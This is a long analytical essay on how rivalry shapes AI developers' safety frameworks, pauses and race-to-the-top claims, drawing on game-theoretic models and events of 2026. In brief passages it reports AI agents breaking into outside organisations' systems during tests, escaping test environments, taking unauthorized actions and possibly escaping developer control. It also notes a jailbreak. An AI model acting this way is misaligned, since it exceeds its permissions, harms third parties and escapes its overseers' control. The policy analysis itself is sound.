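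The developer must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, and others work during training, where outsiders can't see them. Two companies may use different methods that protect equally well.

Finally, the developer has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, that they can easily switch to it, and that the two models together are no more useful to them than either is alone. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

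The argument is weaker still for accidents, because more users means more accidents. For example, a careless developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to five in every million users a year would cause 50 cases among 10 million users. A careful developer with a rate of one in a million would cause 500 cases among 500 million users. If the careful developer lowered its standard to match, its total would rise to 2,500. A large developer can therefore do far more damage by copying a careless small rival than the rival did itself.

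The risk of losing control could add up in a similar way. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

Even perfect assessments could leave everyone less safe. If one developer abandons a safeguard and several others then invoke the clauses that let them do the same, the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Standards can also slip gradually. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) examines the danger of measuring each model against the riskiest ones already available. If each of ten successive releases raises the total risk by 5%, every release looks acceptable compared with the previous one, but the total risk rises by 63%. A developer that kept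 comparing its models with 2023 technology would see the whole increase.

The clauses may also bring legal trouble. A company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard because of a rival would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

#### The case for the clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that once a rival makes a comparable model available without safeguards, their own safeguards prevent less harm. Those safeguards still cost money, delay releases and block some honest users. The argument is reasonable when the rival has released open weights and attackers know about the model and have the computers to run it, because a terrorist can then avoid the safeguards that still block a biologist using Claude.

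OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still lower its safeguards as that developer does, provided it stays slightly more protective.

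### Promises that take effect if others behave well

Before version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises to do more in three situations.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. This policy resembles the game of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can use its lead to take precautions. But developers can hide their best internal models, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close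 behind.

If all the competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary. A single careless or secretive rival releases it from this promise, so the promise is less likely to take effect when there are more rivals. If each competitor had an independent 80% chance of making a strong case, the chance of all of them doing so would be 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

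Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It would not necessarily delay a model to do so, but GovAI considers the promise valuable because it supports a race to the top. It also helps developers with fewer resources catch up on safety, since they can copy a safeguard once a richer rival has shown that it works.

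### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic hoped from the start that other developers would copy its safety policy. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework within months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Imitation can explain why these early frameworks looked alike. Governments had more influence on the later ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks that February, and the shared deadline explains this timing better than imitation does.

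Companies copied the form of each other's safety policies more closely than the content. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies shared elements such as capability thresholds and outside oversight but also differed substantially. Nvidia and Cohere emphasised the risks of particular uses, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often did not say who would decide.

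Some practical safeguards have also spread. Anthropic says that other companies have introduced classifiers similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. A classifier that runs on every conversation is better evidence of a race to the top than a published policy, because it uses compute and annoys some customers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then required frontier developers to have safety frameworks. This limits how far rivalry can weaken the frameworks, since a company can no longer drop its own to match a competitor. But the laws have also led companies to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic had already published its own. A company can keep the legal document modest and put its more ambitious aims in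 a voluntary policy that it can still change.

The law may also explain part of what Anthropic added in version 3. GovAI noted that the information in the Risk Reports is broadly what SB 53 and the EU's code already expect companies to give regulators. Publishing it goes beyond what they expect, but Anthropic would have had to do much of the work anyway.

### Four months without a general release

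Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in February 2026. It offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards, then made them generally available in June. Dario Amodei wrote in October, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

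A delay like this gives defenders time to repair their systems, but only until a follower develops the same ability. If the nearest rival is three months behind, waiting six months protects defenders for at most three. By October, Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

The delay didn't satisfy the US government. In June the White House used export controls to shut down Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, citing a jailbreak of Fable, as *AI #173* describes. Amazon, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor, had told officials about the jailbreak. Whatever its motives, a rival with close access to a developer's models can therefore expose weaknesses that customers would miss.

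Anthropic kept its leading position despite the delay. Its models still topped most independent benchmarks at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The company was able to wait partly because it was ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues' game would predict. It has since paused general releases of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

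### OpenAI tightens its controls

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two causes: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, the first time it had given it to any model, and said Astra needed stronger safeguards.

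OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that percentage stays the same at any scale, the monitoring burdens large and small developers about equally, unlike testing a model, which takes a fixed amount of resources. The extra compute is still a heavy burden for a company that competes on the speed of its research, but OpenAI accepted it without waiting for rivals to do the same.

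### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators, the clearest example of one developer matching another. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the idea, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, and added that oversight should not itself be controlled by a few companies.

Both developers acted on their offers within weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this access to six METR staff, whom it compared to bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can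 redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI brought in more organisations than Anthropic, but its terms may give each of them less freedom.

Early results show the value of access and how rivalry limits it. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's call to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Few companies would choose to publicise such a finding. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This may well be a good reason, since publishing research methods can intensify a race, but it also shows that competition gives a developer a safety argument for keeping its evidence from the public.

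Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. The delay shows that a developer can hold back a product on its own. But Muse acts on its users' behalf, so many of its failures would hurt Meta's own customers. Market pressure is therefore more likely to make a developer delay an agent like Muse than a model that could help someone attack a stranger.

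### Amodei's race to the top and its critics

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer. The dispute began with a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out Calvin's nine complaints.

Four of them concern speed. Anthropic had formed a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of compute and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research. Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two more concern weaker commitments, namely version 3 and the separate framework for regulators, which Calvin said had no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

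After Claude hacked into outsiders' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals. It later retreated from that position. The company had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

Amodei replied on 21 October that the four complaints about speed described ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, and that the two changes to Anthropic's commitments gave it necessary flexibility. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the last three matters better. In response to Calvin's list, Amodei named nine decisions that had made AI safer to the company's disadvantage, including holding back Mythos, supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies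 under Chinese control.

Amodei generally defended Anthropic's approach as a race to the top, in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. Amodei argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that because so many companies can now build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on *how* they build it.

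The nine decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires rivals to follow. Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser biological safeguards than Anthropic's. As far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier developer to refuse sales to Chinese-controlled companies. Rivals have followed it more readily on published frameworks and evaluators, which lose them fewer customers.

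Amodei's argument also limits how much safety Anthropic can offer. If Anthropic's influence depends on being at the frontier, any precaution that would cause it to lose that position looks harmful, and buying more compute looks like part of the safety plan. Calvin's complaints about speed are therefore complaints about the strategy itself. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) accepted that it might be right to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would, but argued that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice. Supporting stricter laws is one way to meet that duty, and Calvin and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic's record on this is good enough.

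### What best explains each change?

| Change | Best explanation | Did the developer have a lead? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks, 2023–24 | Imitation of Anthropic | OpenAI probably did |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, February 2025 | A promise to governments | No |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | Rivalry | Not a clear one |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Expected rivalry, slow governments and inconclusive tests | Yes, by Amodei's account |
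| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Evidence of the model's hacking ability | Yes |
| OpenAI publishes a framework for regulators, May 2026 | Regulation | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and adds monitoring, August 2026 | An incident and new test results | Not among released models |
| OpenAI matches Anthropic's offer on evaluators, September to November 2026 | Rivalry, after incidents at both companies | No |

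These changes had mixed causes, so deciding how much rivals influenced them is a matter of judgement. OpenAI, for example, said that its August measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. Its agreement to accept evaluators also came after that attack, so it might have invited them even if Anthropic hadn't. But Altman replied directly to Amodei and promised the same kind of access, so imitation is the most likely reason for the timing.

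Rivalry explains changes in developers' promises better than it explains changes in the safeguards they use. The competitor clauses and version 3 loosened commitments about future models, but none of the changes in the table removed a safeguard from a model already in use. The most expensive precautions followed an incident or an alarming test result. This is somewhat reassuring about current models, but the loosened promises were meant for more capable ones, and developers would lose the most by stopping at that stage.

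Whether a developer is ahead of its rivals doesn't determine how cautious it is. In February 2026 Anthropic had a model that it believed was months ahead of its rivals. It kept that model from the public and, in the same month, withdrew its promise to pause if future models became too dangerous. Its lead was large enough to let it delay one release, but not secure enough for it to commit to future pauses. OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic's models were ahead on most public benchmarks, so a developer can also slow down when it is behind if something alarms it enough.

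## Can rivals hold back without an outside rule?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 before any law required it. A developer that does this gives something up immediately and gains only if its rivals respond well. The one-shot games in earlier sections leave out that response because each player chooses only once.

### A race with a brake

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm in the model can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment, whereas in their earlier model a firm that stopped could not start again. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds.

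The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, more slowly than the capability of a firm that races. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a follower adds none by racing to catch up. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the model it has already built stays dangerous until safety catches up.

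A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at rate *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind always races, and the leader decides whether and when to stop and wait for it.

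The danger determines which strategy can be an equilibrium. The condition is simplest if the yearly hazard rate is a constant *λ* above the threshold. The last column uses the invented values *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5.

| Equilibrium | General condition | Hazard rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year |
| Racing or pacing | *λ* between the two limits | 5% to 20% a year |
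| Pacing only | *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% a year |

The factor 1 − *g* is the speed a firm gives up by pacing. When both firms pace, each loses the growth it would have had from advancing together, which is *α* − *β* per unit of speed. When a leader paces and its rival keeps racing, the leader loses the full *α* per unit, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The danger must therefore be much greater to justify slowing down alone than to justify slowing down together.

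Between the limits, both firms can end up racing even though both would be better off pacing. At a hazard rate of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace and only 6.7 times if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a racing rival, lets it catch up and then resumes racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed, but even that small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm from slowing down.

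Patient firms find pacing easier to sustain, because the worst danger from racing comes later. Faster safety progress also helps, because pacing then means giving up less speed. But when the danger rises steadily with distance above the threshold, the bad equilibrium, in which firms race, remains even if safety advances almost as fast as racing firms do.

### What a leader gives up

In the pacing strategy, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then the two move together. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for joint restraint. It will do this when safety is close enough behind, because the wait is short. When safety is far behind, the leader would lose its lead and spend a long time exposed to danger, so it keeps racing. In some cases the best plan is to race for a while and then stop.

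In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower races until it is level with the leader, whether or not it intends to cooperate, and only then either paces itself or keeps racing. A leader that slows down therefore can't tell which kind of rival it has until the follower catches up. A follower's haste needn't mean it is unwilling to cooperate, whereas in the models of Stafford and colleagues a follower just behind is the most likely to gamble. The difference comes from Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a follower's system can't cause a disaster. That assumption is open to question, because OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead of Anthropic when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

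Both firms also have the same top speed, so the model covers a head start but not a lasting advantage in compute. A follower with a third of the leader's chips might take years to catch up, and a leader facing that delay would presumably not wait at all.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the danger. Real developers disagree about it, and this matters a lot near the lower limit. In the example above, a firm that put the hazard rate at 3% would race whatever its rival did, even if the true rate were 10%. In the model, the firms count only their own lost profits in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted harm to everyone else.

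### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Developers use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between when a firm builds a capability and when its rival sees it. Each firm paces until it sees its rival do something inconsistent with pacing, and then races forever. A firm that cheats can therefore race for a period *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* that the rival can never close.

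Pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable lag is about eight months at a hazard rate of 6% and more than three years at 10%. Above the upper limit of 20%, pacing is possible with any lag. Secrecy undermines pacing most when the danger is barely large enough for the firms to want restraint.

Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, when it argued that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. It wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR, because an outsider who tracks internal research can shorten the lag. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR access. But this depends on the rival learning what the evaluator sees, and Anthropic redacted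 key evidence from METR's report to keep it from rivals. An evaluator could perhaps report a developer's pace without revealing its methods, which is roughly what METR did.

### Races among imitators

Firms may not calculate as well as Fudenberg and Koh assume. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers simply copy whichever behaviour has worked best, so successful strategies spread through the population.

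In the simplest case, two developers race for a prize so large that nothing else matters. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development but carries a probability *p* of losing everything. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones share it sooner, if they don't fail, and an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes it all. Two results follow:

- developers as a group earn more by being safe if *p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *s*
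- imitation spreads safe behaviour only if *p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. The dilemma occurs between them, where reckless behaviour spreads although all the developers would earn more by being careful. Below 33%, the developers gain from taking the risk, so a rule that forced them to be safe would cost them money. This calculation leaves out losses to outsiders.

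In the original model, any developer may interact with any other. Cimpeanu, Han and colleagues published a version in 2022 in which developers form a network and only neighbours influence each other. When a few developers have far more connections than the rest, a dilemma arises under a considerably narrower range of conditions, and persuading those few can change the behaviour of the whole population. This is one of the few formal results in which inequality between developers helps. But the inequality is in influence rather than in compute or data, and other developers may not imitate a company just because it has many chips.

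### People and language models in the same race

Domingos and Han turned this kind of race into an experiment with people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later put language models into the same game. Two players act as companies, and in each round both secretly choose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The unsafe move also earns more that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player is safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other is unsafe.

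The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players never know which round is the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. The winner then risks a setback that would wipe out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds, with no risk of a setback.

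The average race lasts nine rounds. At that length, the rules give a player these expected earnings.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always safe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10% the players do slightly better if both are unsafe. At the two higher levels they do far better if both are safe, but a player whose rival is always unsafe still loses by being safe. The table doesn't show that a single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize against a rival that never makes one. In a nine-round race, that move carries a setback risk of at most 10% and earns about 99 on average instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore easy to exploit, and a player needs to be able to answer an unsafe move with one of its own.

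Evolutionary theory predicts that the most common strategy will be to race throughout when the maximum risk is 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the other player when it is 60%, and to start safe and then copy the other player when it is 90%.

The players did not follow this neatly. Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions, and found no clear difference in how players behaved. Exploring the data afterwards, they found that a player's later unsafe moves were linked to the opponent's previous move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own first move. Because these links were not part of the planned comparison, they still need testing in another experiment. If the links hold up, how a race begins matters as much as how dangerous it is.

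Pham and colleagues ran seven language models through the game and found no common way of playing. Models that made unsafe moves about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's past moves and to being behind. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall as players were added.

The models also answered 41 questions testing whether they understood the rules, the state of play and the payoffs. A model could recite the rules and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a move was worth. Giving it the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two moves, could change how it played, even though the game was the same. A language model's restraint in this game is therefore poor evidence of how a careful planner, let alone a company, would act.

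Larger races also change the payoffs. When everyone plays safe, each of two players earns 1 a round, but each of five loses 0.2, because the same benefits are split among more players while safety still reduces each player's payoff by the same amount. The prize is also split more ways. Any of these differences could explain a change in behaviour between two players and five.

Such games can test whether people see the logic of a race, and the human results suggest that players respond strongly to a rival's last move. But the game differs from the situation facing Anthropic or Google because the setback hits only the winner. A reckless player can take the prize and some of the round earnings from its rival, but it can't cause a shared catastrophe or harm outsiders, the two risks that make frontier AI different from an ordinary gamble. The players also can't talk to each other, publish a policy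 or ask for a law, all of which developers did in 2026.

### From September's essay to the White House

By September several developers had reason to think the danger was higher than they had assumed. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. By then, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers must coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

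Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, proposed three steps. Companies would bring in evaluators with employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two need governments.

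Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh note, while Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown. The sequence makes sense in their model. A run of incidents raises everyone's estimate of the hazard, and a higher hazard can move an industry from the region where only racing is stable to the one where pacing is also possible. In that middle region, the firms still have to agree on which equilibrium they are in, and public statements are one way to do that. But a company gives up nothing by making such a statement, so it is little evidence of what the company will do.

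The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September was the closest thing to a joint commitment. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

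Under the one-page accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord isn't legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

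The outside auditors could still help rivals hold back if they told them something about each other's internal progress, but the accord doesn't require that. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies' results may not be comparable. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate. However, an explicit agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law.

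Releases went on much as before, and any effect of the accord on their pace is hard to find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, but customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Google and Meta also released new models that autumn.

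### What Anthropic paused

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, describes several separate measures. Many headlines then reported that Anthropic had paused its next model.

| Measure | Extent | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new advanced models | On hold, while existing models stay on sale | When Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are good enough |
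| Pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of the next model | Moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work |
| Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | A wait of 14 days after training, with safety research exempt | No date given, since it is an experiment |
| Transfers of technical staff to safety and security | Dozens already moved, and more than 100 others moving | Indefinite for those already moved |

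The hold on releases may be narrower than it sounds. Eadicicco describes it as covering new advanced models in general, but Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* refers to *some* launches. Even if Anthropic holds back general release, it could still offer a model to chosen partners, as it did with Mythos in the spring. Rojas (2026) confirms in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models are unaffected.

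Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is the most useful of the sceptical replies. Its first point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't check the delay. Its second is that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, to protect it better against theft. The second point partly answers the first, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, which makes it more credible that Anthropic did postpone something. But the filing can't establish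 how long the delay will be or whether Anthropic was ready to start in November.

The cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not panic, but an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, so some funds had to buy them regardless of the essay.

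Anthropic had other reasons to pause the release besides the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that recruits on its reputation for care has to answer such critics, whatever its rivals do.

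Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The company therefore considers a wait four to six times as long acceptable if its rivals must observe it too, which gives a rough idea of the disadvantage of acting alone. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an untested procedure. The rest fits Gan's finding that one developer's restraint brings only part of the benefit of a rule for all.

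### Did the others follow?

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity as one shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ. OpenAI also published its own progress on perplexity, although competitors could use the figures.

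Publishing those figures may encourage restraint more than the proposal itself would. Regular reports from developers on a common measure would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided that the reports covered unreleased AI models and someone checked the figures.

OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay. It pointed instead to its own decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said had hurt it competitively. It also argued that without common standards, developers that put safety first would be at a disadvantage. This is consistent with its June statement that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

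Over the year the two companies took turns pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some work after its own incidents but had resumed most of that work by 1 September. OpenAI slowed again in September and Anthropic in November. If either had been copying the other, as the successful strategies in the race game do, the pauses should have overlapped more. They followed each company's own incidents, test results and critics more closely than they followed the rival's last move.

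Both the leader and a rival without a clear lead held back. Anthropic had the top-ranked model when it announced its November measures, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits before going further. OpenAI slowed down twice without a clear lead, which the follower in their model would not do, nor would the laggards in most race models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems had become dangerous to OpenAI itself. It could not safely train agents that escaped from its test environments, so part of the pause was in its own interest regardless of what Anthropic did.

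Amodei's account of the race to the top helps explain why OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer on evaluators but not its delay. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This pressure works well for something a company can adopt easily and advertise to recruits. It is much weaker for a delay, because a rival that doesn't delay can offer researchers the chance to work on a better model.

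Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by building at the frontier to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also grants that a company in second place can set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying in front no matter what.

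### The Chinese developers

None of the six companies that signed the accord is Chinese, and the standard objection to an American slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China. Amodei shares part of this worry and rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one. If the lead is closer to the four months that Epoch AI estimated for released models, the delay would use up more than a third of it.

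Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to restrain China, mainly limits on chip sales. Restraint then depends on unequal compute. A leader can pause without being overtaken if its follower has few chips, but this gives the follower no reason to hold back and may give it a reason to hurry. To cooperate, each side would need some way to see what the other is doing. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would not reveal a secret training run.

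Trump has continued to support rapid AI development, and the accord lets each signatory set its own pace. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay in January if its safety work isn't good enough by then. Its rivals will have had at least six more weeks to close the gap. If they catch up, their next choice will be better evidence of whether they intend to hold back than anything they signed in September.

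## Would safety rules or a joint slowdown entrench the largest developers?

Anthropic's training delay binds only Anthropic, but a law or an agreement could bind its rivals too. In most models of AI races, binding them all would do far more for safety, but it could also protect the companies already ahead. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law with the Justice Department. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

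In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, or bending an industry's rules to their own advantage. He warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

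### How a rule could protect the leaders

Safety rules most familiarly entrench large developers through fixed costs, which weigh most on small developers. A rule can even raise a leader's profits if it forces competitors to close. Suppose the required safety work costs every developer $100 million a year. Two start-ups with revenue of $200 million each have to close, and half their revenue moves to a leader that keeps 85 cents of each extra dollar. The leader gains $170 million, which leaves it $70 million ahead after the cost of its own safety work. A company's willingness to pay for a rule therefore doesn't prove that it supports the rule for safety reasons.

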